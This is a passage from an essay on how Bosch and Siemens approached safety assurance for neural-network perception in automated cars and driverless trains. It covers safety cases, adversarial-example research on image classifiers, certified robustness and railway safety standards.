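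Bosch chose a fairly easy target, a network that finds objects in camera images for a collision-avoidance system. Bosch would train the network before release and put the same version in every car, and other parts of the vehicle could check its output. An end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into steering and braking, would have only a broad requirement such as "avoid collisions with other vehicles", and measurable success would be much harder to define.

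The top claim is that the remaining risk from the detector's "functional insufficiencies" is acceptable. These are shortcomings such as a tendency to miss wheelchairs. A separate argument based on ISO 26262 must cover hardware faults and ordinary bugs.

A performance requirement sits below the top claim, but the engineers left its values blank. The detector must locate people from a distance of X1, with a lateral accuracy of X2, a rate of missed people of X3 and a rate of false alarms of X4. The values can depend on the car's speed or on the time left before a collision, and the other sensors may allow a higher X3.

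The requirement rests on three assumptions:

- Engineers know which kinds of objects the car will meet, and how often.
- The detector's inputs are good enough. The camera, for example, can show a person clearly at 100 metres.
- The chosen kind of network is capable of the required performance, given suitable data and settings.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on such assumptions. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels 18 metres during half a second of processing and another 81 while braking at 8 metres per second squared, so detecting a person at 100 metres leaves just enough room to stop. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only half that deceleration, the car needs about 181 metres, so it could hit the person even if the detector met its requirement.

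The argument then splits into five claims, one for each cause of inadequate performance. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann sorted their evidence by type, and each claim needs several types, so the last column only roughly matches evidence to claims.

| Claim | What could go wrong | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The training data reflect a well-defined environment | Children running into the road hardly appear in the data | Volume of data, coverage of known critical scenarios, a search for unknown ones |
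| The detector copes when the world changes | Clothing and vehicles change, and people drive differently around automated cars | Checks on the road that the mix of detected objects still matches the assumptions |
| It behaves uniformly within critical kinds of situation | An adversarial example gets a completely different label | Maps of the pixels that influenced an answer, estimates of uncertainty |
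| It works in the car as it did in training | The car filters images differently, or the training software has a bug | Pixel maps that expose hidden correlations, component and vehicle tests |
| It survives changes to the vehicle | A new lens or camera height upsets it | Vehicle tests, including tests of situations that the old version handled |

The last claim requires an update to handle safely every situation that the old version handled safely, so higher overall accuracy is not enough. Suppose the old detector finds 970 of 1,000 pedestrians and an update finds 980. The claim still fails if the old version found five of the 20 pedestrians that the update misses.

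Developers can use estimates of a network's uncertainty to decide where to look for problems. Some uncertainty comes from noise in the observation, such as a grainy image at night, and extra training data won't reduce it. The rest comes from the model. If this model uncertainty is unusually high for one type of vehicle, the training data for that type may be inadequate.

The weakest part of the case is the step from the evidence to the top claim. Good data coverage, plausible pixel maps and passed tests all give more reason to trust the detector, but the argument doesn't show how to estimate the remaining risk from them. There is also no proof that the list of causes is complete. The third assumption, that a network can reach the required performance, comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it is much of what a sceptic would want shown. Burton and his co-authors acknowledged most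 of this. They presented the work as an illustration rather than a comprehensive safety case, and expected the evidence to require "entirely new verification techniques".

### Teaching a network to notice tampering

By February 2017, four researchers in Renningen, near Stuttgart, listed the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence as their affiliation. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) left a classifier unchanged and attached a small second network, the detector, to one of its inner layers. If the detector raised an alarm, a car could stop driving itself and ask a person to take over.

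Their main classifier had 32 layers and correctly labelled 91.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They made an altered copy of each training image, froze the classifier's weights, and trained the detector to distinguish the copies from the originals. The detector could then recognise other attacks that were similar to or weaker than the one it had trained on.

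Metzen and colleagues anticipated that an attacker might also know about the detector. They designed an attack in which each step changes the pixels partly to cause a wrong label and partly to evade the detector, with a weight between 0 and 1 setting the balance. To counter it, they trained the detector on newly generated attacks of this kind, choosing the weight at random each time.

Carlini and Wagner, who had already broken defensive distillation, rebuilt the detector for *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). It caught 99% of simple attacks, but against a stronger one, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. NVIDIA's car processed 30 images a second, so the detector would raise about eight false alarms every second. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack with knowledge of the detector, they evaded it completely, and the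 altered images still looked the same as the originals. A similar detector, described in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, learned to spot fast-gradient images but missed an attack that changes only a few pixels.

### One pattern that hides pedestrians

Two months after the detector paper, the Bosch group and two colleagues at the University of Freiburg turned to semantic segmentation, a task closer to driving, in which a network labels every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) looked for a single pattern that, when added to any street image, would make the network miss the pedestrians but leave its other labels unchanged.

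They used Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from 44 cities. For each of the 1,700 training images that contained pedestrians, they made a target output by taking the network's own output and replacing the pedestrian labels with the label of the nearest background. They then built the pattern with the small-step method of Kurakin and colleagues, taking 60 steps of one brightness level within a set limit. They chose each step to bring the outputs for all the images closer to their targets on average.

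Pedestrians cover few pixels, so an attack that counts all pixels equally mostly protects the background. It hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels. The group therefore put nearly all the weight on the pedestrians, with these results on images the attack had not seen:

| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 94% |
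| 5 | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 93% | 87% |

A person would notice a change of 10 only on closer inspection. Another pattern of that strength made the network output one fixed street scene whatever image it was given, with 91% of the pixels matching that scene.

The pedestrian pattern also worked on CamVid, a different collection of street scenes, where it hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels. When applied to another network, the fixed-scene pattern cut the output's overlap with the correct labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, but it did not produce the scene the attackers wanted.

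Metzen and colleagues stressed that their attack needs exact control over the digital image and that nobody had yet shown a practical attack against automated driving. The figures are also percentages of pixels, not of people, so an emergency-braking system might still react to the remaining 8%. With 14% of the background altered, someone looking at the output would probably become suspicious.

Even so, the result weakens one piece of evidence in the safety case. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann had proposed checking that an object seen in one image also appears in the next, which reveals when a detector briefly misses a pedestrian. A fixed pattern can hide the same pedestrian in image after image, so the check may find no inconsistency. Comparison with radar would help more, because a change to the camera image doesn't affect the radar.

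### Outside researchers and provable defences

The evidence of Bosch's links with universities is mainly the authorship of its papers. Freiburg took part in the segmentation work. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) proposed a remedy soon after *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* appeared. By November 2018 Burton, then Bosch's chief expert for safety, was also a fellow of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York. These records show collaboration, but they begin in 2017 and so can't confirm that Bosch approached verification groups in 2015 or 2016.

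The tie closest to formal verification ran through Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who also served as chief scientist for AI research at Bosch's centre. In 2017 he and Eric Wong published a way to train networks whose resistance to small changes could be proved. Instead of splitting each ReLU into an on case and an off case, they enclosed it in a triangle. If its input x can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the output y must satisfy

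- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ 0.75 × (x + 1)

At x = 0 the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75, although the real ReLU gives 0. The enlarged problem includes every output the network can produce and some it cannot. If no wrong label can get the highest score in the enlarged problem, the network is safe for that input; otherwise the answer is unknown. This check needs so much less computation than an exact search that the training program can repeat it during training and push the weights towards networks that are easy to prove robust.

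Wong and Kolter guaranteed an error of at most 5.8% on handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. A 2018 follow-up, written with Metzen and Frank Schmidt of Bosch, lowered this bound to 3.1%. It also guaranteed an error of at most 36.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, when each pixel could change by up to two brightness levels. A pedestrian detector would need a much lower bound.

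### How good is the evidence?

Burton described the practical problem in the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018). A network might rate an object in one video frame as 83% likely to be a pedestrian, then rate the same object in the next, almost identical frame as 26% likely to be a pedestrian and 67% likely to be a road sign. He wanted radar and cameras to work in parallel, with both learned and conventional algorithms. He also thought no safety argument made at design time could be perfect, so manufacturers would have to keep monitoring the detector's performance on the road.

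Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues returned to the gap between evidence and claim in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019). They treated the detector's requirement as a contract under which the detector must meet its guarantees with at least a stated probability, provided the assumptions hold. A test result is evidence that the detector does so only if a good score on the test set implies good enough performance over all the inputs the contract covers.

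Suppose the contract allows one miss in 10,000 partly hidden pedestrians. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 test cases without a miss would be enough, if they resemble real traffic. But suppose people behind prams make up 1% of real cases and the test set contains none. A detector that misses half of them could still pass the test, yet its true rate would be 50 misses in 10,000, which is 50 times the allowed rate.

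Burton and colleagues, who now included two York researchers, therefore asked four questions about any evidence: whether the method can find the relevant faults, whether its measurement tracks real performance, whether the samples are representative, and whether the result can be extended to the whole range of inputs.

The researchers tried this on a pedestrian detector trained on CityPersons, a set of street images with labelled people. They chose ten of the network's internal channels that responded to the lower body, then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images. The channels responded in about 80% to 85% of cases when the legs were visible, but in only 5% to 25% when they were covered. The researchers concluded that a detector can score well on ordinary tests while relying too heavily on legs. The experiment is suggestive, but they had selected the channels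 for responding to legs, so a drop was to be expected. The figures also don't show how many people the detector would miss if something such as a pram hid their legs.

They also applied the same four questions to formal verification, using the method of Huang and colleagues as the example. They accepted its exhaustive search as sound within a bounded region. But the search starts from particular images, so the result depends heavily on the choice of images. It was also unclear how resistance to small changes relates to the rate at which a car misses pedestrians, or how to extend the result beyond the regions searched. They concluded that existing methods in general, including tests, provide evidence "of only limited value" for a safety case.

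This criticism of local robustness proofs seems fair, and it explains why better solvers alone would not have satisfied these engineers. A faster verifier could check more images, but someone would still have to show that those images represent the conditions cars meet on the road.

### Where the argument went next

The later work focused on the causes of failures. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers and colleagues (2020) adopted the vocabulary of ISO 21448, the standard that covers failures without a malfunction. It describes a chain of events in which a road condition exposes a weakness in the network, the network gives a wrong output, and the car may behave dangerously. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) used the same chain to argue against simply correcting wrong outputs, much as Foretellix had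 warned about retraining on wheelchair images. If a detector misses a pedestrian at dusk, the cause might be too few dusk images, careless labels or sensitivity to camera noise, and each needs a different remedy.

After moving to the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, Burton wrote a chapter with Hellert and colleagues for *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (2022) that brought together Bosch, Volkswagen and the supplier Continental. It addressed a question left open in 2017, how to derive acceptance criteria for the learned function, and combined several methods to estimate the function's performance and limit its weaknesses. Other companies had also adopted the format. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg applied it at the lighting and electronics supplier Hella in *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification*, and *Strategy to Increase the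 Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) called such arguments promising.

In its published work, Bosch relied mainly on structured argument, with formal verification as one possible source of evidence. Its engineers may have worked differently inside product programmes. Structured argument makes sense for a camera system because a safety case can include radar checks, data collection and monitoring after sale, none of which a proof about the network alone would cover. It also leaves more to judgement, since a reviewer has to decide whether the evidence is enough.

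Researchers are still working on proofs for end-to-end steering networks, the kind whose requirements the Bosch engineers considered so difficult to measure in 2017. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) concerns proofs about how such networks steer in conditions nobody has driven in.

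## Siemens: railways, industrial control and IEC 61508

Siemens, the German engineering group, builds trains, railway signalling, and control systems for factories and power stations. It used neural networks in steel rolling and gas turbines long before it considered using one to detect people on railway lines. The earlier uses probably raised few safety concerns, because conventional controls could keep the plant within its limits regardless of the network's output.

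Suppose a rolling mill squeezes hot steel between two rolls, and the force stretches the mill's frame by 1 millimetre for every 5 meganewtons. The stretching widens the gap between the rolls, so the steel comes out thicker than the initial gap. If a network predicts a force of 10 meganewtons, the control system sets an initial gap of 1 millimetre to get steel 3 millimetres thick. If the force is actually 11 meganewtons, the steel comes out 3.2 millimetres thick. A conventional controller then measures the thickness and corrects the gap, and a separate limit stops the mill before the force can damage it, so a bad prediction only wastes some steel.

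A driverless train can't steer around a person on the track, so it has to brake in time. Braking at 0.8 metres per second squared from 120 kilometres an hour, it needs about 690 metres to stop. In a camera image 4,000 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a person half a metre across at that distance is only two or three pixels wide. If the network misses them, a conventional brake controller can't detect the mistake. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight* (2023) points out that, unlike in a car, the system must also work out whether an obstacle is on the train's own track.

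### What the standards say about artificial intelligence

IEC 61508, the general safety standard that ISO 26262 adapts for cars, has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, the probability of a dangerous failure must be below 0.1 at SIL 1 and below 0.0001 at SIL 4. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, used the same four levels and added a lower one for software with little effect on safety.

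Like ISO 26262, both standards have tables that grade development methods for each level. IEC 61508's table for software architecture lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. EN 50128 had a similar entry. A developer may still use a method rated "not recommended" by justifying it to the safety assessor.

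Some readers take the entry to cover all artificial intelligence. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an early 2018 blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, stated that the standard did not recommend AI above SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) described AI as previously "forbidden" in industry.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, read the entry more narrowly. Braband works for Siemens Mobility, the group's rail business, and Schäbe for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They noted that the next entry in the table concerns dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a failure. Part 7 of the standard likewise describes AI as support for "fault forecasting (calculating trends), fault correction, maintenance and supervisory actions". On this interpretation, the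 warning is about control systems that might, for example, guess a broken sensor's value and keep operating. The entry would not apply to a network that detects people during normal operation, because that network is an ordinary feature of the system.

The narrow reading fits the wording better. The current edition of IEC 61508 also dates from 2010, two years before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, so its writers are unlikely to have had deep image classifiers in mind. But "supervisory actions" could cover more than repairs, and Braband and Schäbe explained the warning by saying that such a system becomes unpredictable, which is also a common objection to learned detectors.

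Even if the narrow reading is right and the discouraging table entry does not apply, a developer would still have no accepted way to meet the rest of IEC 61508. Ladkin (2024) observed in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the standard's techniques do not handle "black box" software whose internal workings nobody can analyse.

A change of wording has largely settled the argument for railways. In November 2023 the European standards body CENELEC replaced EN 50128 with EN 50716 (*Railway Applications*, 2023). The entry in the new table is called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" and no longer mentions fault correction. The table neither recommends nor discourages these techniques for software in the lowest grade, now called "basic integrity".

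A draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), would clarify this entry, which has been misunderstood, without changing the requirements. It would explain that the table mainly concerns the design of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools, such as a program that helps engineers write tests. It would also give examples of AI uses that don't affect safety. The drafters considered standards for verifying AI in safety-critical fields too immature to justify looser rules.

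### Treating a network as a statistical model

Braband and Schäbe wanted to assess a learned model the way engineers assess other statistical models. A hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, so analysts can assign a safety integrity level (SIL) without considering whether the system contains a neural network. The developer then has to show that the network meets that level, which is the difficult part.

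They compared training with fitting a straight line to points on a graph. The statistician Anscombe had constructed four sets of points with nearly identical summary statistics and fitted lines. One set scatters around a line, one follows a curve, one contains an outlier, and in one a single distant point determines the slope. A developer who looked only at the summary statistics could not tell the good fit from the bad ones. The developer of a network therefore has to justify the type of model, the training data, the treatment of outliers and the measure of error.

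A mathematical theorem seems to help with choosing the type of model, because it shows that a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function as closely as required. Braband and Schäbe suggested using such a network for dependable applications, although they recognised that someone would have to justify assuming that the function is continuous. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training on a limited set of images will find them.

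Like ISO 26262, IEC 61508 sets numerical limits for random hardware failures but not for software faults. Braband and Schäbe proposed allocating part of the hardware limit to the neural network. At SIL 1, for example, half of the permitted failure probability of 0.1 could go to hardware and half to the network. They split the network's 0.05 into 0.025 for dangerous misclassifications and 0.025 for the chance that developers have misjudged the model's parameters.

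Their worked example sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement that follows a bell curve in each group. The same calculation works for "person" and "clear track". Suppose readings for people average 0, readings for clear track average 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The train brakes whenever the reading is below a threshold. If developers knew the figures for people exactly, a threshold of 1.96 would miss 2.5% of them. In practice they estimate the average and spread from examples, and must allow for the worst values that the examples make plausible. If the estimates happen to come out at exactly 0 and 1, the thresholds are:

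| Examples of people | Threshold needed | Clear readings that make the train brake |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 2% |
| 100 | 2.56 | 7% |
| 10 | 4.80 | 79% |

With too little data, the train is therefore either unsafe or useless. At SIL 4, the same split of the budget allows the system to miss one person in 40,000. Even with unlimited examples, the threshold would have to be about 4.06, and the train would brake for just over half of all clear readings. The result would also depend on the shape of the bell curve four standard deviations from its centre, where there are hardly any examples to check it.

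Braband and Schäbe called the example academic because it assumes that the true distribution is known. Nobody knows the distribution of camera images, which are each made up of thousands of numbers. The training data must also represent every place where the train will run, including how those places change and events too rare for anyone to have recorded. An error budget calculated for separate images may also allow far too many misses, because a detector tends to miss several images in a row.

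Operating experience could replace some of this analysis, but Braband and Schäbe gave the requirement as 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A fleet of 500 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need about 14 months to reach the first figure and 120 years to reach the second. The SIL 4 figure may be a misprint. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below, so SIL 4 would require 3 billion hours, or 1,200 years for the same fleet.

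They saw two ways to avoid the full assessment. The developer can show that the network's errors have no critical consequences, or add a simpler conventional system that checks every dangerous decision and can block it. Both options suit the rolling mill, but neither suits a train that relies on a network to detect people, because the conventional system would also have to detect them.

Braband and Schäbe ended by asking researchers under what assumptions anyone can make a safety argument for a learned classifier that sorts points on a flat surface into two classes, and how an engineer could check those assumptions in practice. The problem was deliberately small. If researchers can't solve it in two dimensions, they have little hope of solving it for camera images. Braband and Schäbe knew of no complete published safety argument for any AI application.

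### What industry asked researchers for

Braband also contributed to SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications*. SafeTRANS is a German network of companies and research institutes that work on safe transport systems. It released the roadmap on 1 December 2023, but had submitted a slightly different version to Germany's research ministry in December 2021. Siemens, Bosch, Volkswagen, SAP, the machine builder Trumpf and the car-parts maker ZF provided the industrial priorities, and academics in AI and formal methods drew up the research challenges.

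The roadmap uses Paris Metro line 1 as an example of a driverless system with a narrow operational design domain, meaning the set of conditions in which a system may operate. The design of the line and its stations keeps people and other trains out of the train's way, so the train doesn't have to recognise them. Extending such barriers to a whole regional network would be expensive. In open surroundings, the contributors saw several obstacles to certification:

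- A learned detector has no explicit specification comparable to the signalling rule that two trains must never occupy the same section of track.
- Testers can't rely on one input to stand for a group of similar ones, because insignificant changes may alter the output.
- Engineers divide a safety target among components according to how each one can fail, and they don't understand well enough how networks fail.
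- The surroundings change. A city's training data from 2000 contain no electric scooters, so the safety case has to be revised as well as the network.

SafeTRANS asked for research on all of these, in eight groups of challenges. The contributors asked the verification community for methods that analyse a network together with the program around it, and for new kinds of network that are easier to certify. They criticised the usual proofs of local robustness because the permitted changes to an image had little to do with real hazards, and because the proofs took no account of how dangerous each error would be. They also suggested that requiring resistance to every worst-case change might be too strict, since such resistance tends to reduce accuracy. Bosch engineers had made a similar criticism in 2019.

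The roadmap is less useful for setting priorities. The contributors scored each challenge from 0 to 1 for how much it would help with an industrial problem. In the example they printed, on demonstrating system safety, they gave 43 of the 47 challenges a 1.

It still clearly records companies telling researchers what they needed, but it dates from 2021, several years after the claimed requests of 2015 and 2016. Siemens Mobility also supported a York study, *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Hunter, McDermid and colleagues, 2025). Burton, who had worked on Bosch's safety case, co-wrote it. These documents date from 2020 or later, so they can't confirm that Siemens sponsored verification research or approached a verification group between 2015 and 2018.

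### safe.trAIn and the driverless regional train

In January 2022 Siemens began leading safe.trAIn, a project to work out how a driverless regional train that uses AI to detect obstacles could win approval. RailTarget reported a budget of about €23 million and 17 partners, including Siemens Mobility, the inspection company TÜV Nord Systems and Edge Case Research. The project aimed at GoA 4, the highest grade of railway automation, in which a train runs with no driver or attendant on board but a control centre can intervene.

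The team found no safety standard that described how to develop or assess a learned component. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) therefore proposed a development cycle in which developers repeat verification and safety assessment whenever they retrain the network, so that they do not rely on evidence about the old version.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) works through part of the safety argument for a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. The researchers started from known weaknesses of learned models, such as inaccurate labels, problems with artificial images and lack of robustness. They turned each concern into goals and then into checkable requirements, and looked for measures that would provide evidence that the requirements were met.

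In a hypothetical case, concern about inaccurate labels might lead to a requirement that fewer than 1% of training images have the track marked in the wrong place. By the 3/n rule, inspectors could support this at 95% confidence by checking 300 randomly chosen images and finding no such error. This requirement is far easier to assess than a general claim that the data are good, but someone still has to justify the 1% limit. As with Bosch's safety case, removing the known concerns also does not show that the list of concerns is complete.

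Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute for safe software, led the effort to combine the evidence into a safety case. The team also explored redundant designs and tested its concept in simulation. The project ended on 31 March 2025, according to *Safe.trAIn*, the final report of the German standards institute DIN (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025). The electrical engineering association VDE lists among the results a safety architecture, a virtual test field, a safety case concept and two specifications that VDE had initiated, one on terminology and one on describing a train's operating conditions. The GoA 4 system remained a concept tested in simulation, so the project did not show that an authority would approve it for passengers.

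Another project, AutomatedTrain, put hardware on real trains by choosing an easier task. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German railway's digitalisation programme, the project's trains drive themselves to and from sidings without passengers, at no more than 40 kilometres an hour. At the braking rate used earlier, a train at that speed stops in about 77 metres instead of 690. The partners presented the results in Berlin on 8 September 2026, including tests with a Siemens Mireo train. Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026) describes these as a demonstration of technical feasibility, which falls short of approval for regular service.

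### The general standards by 2026

In 2022 KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, reported in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI. There were no plans to add any in the revision then under way. Instead, the experts responsible for the standard worked with an AI committee on a separate document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which came out in January 2024. It discusses how AI relates to IEC 61508 but, as a technical report, contains no requirements.

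Ladkin also criticised the report's description of an AI system. The report separates a learned model, which holds knowledge, from a conventional algorithm that uses the model, for example to make a prediction. This separation does not fit NASA's F-15, in which the adaptive controller itself issued commands to the control surfaces. The objection matters less for a fixed obstacle detector, because its output is a kind of prediction that conventional software can act on.

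Industrial control had a similar gap. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) noted that IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, did not consider neural networks in safety systems. By then, the better verification tools could prove some properties of networks with tens of thousands of ReLUs. Plant requirements are also easier to state, such as a temperature that must never exceed 60 degrees. Railway engineers still lacked a comparable requirement for detecting people on the track. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed three areas where railways needed more research before they could use AI in safety-related work: robustness, explainability and the definition of operating conditions.
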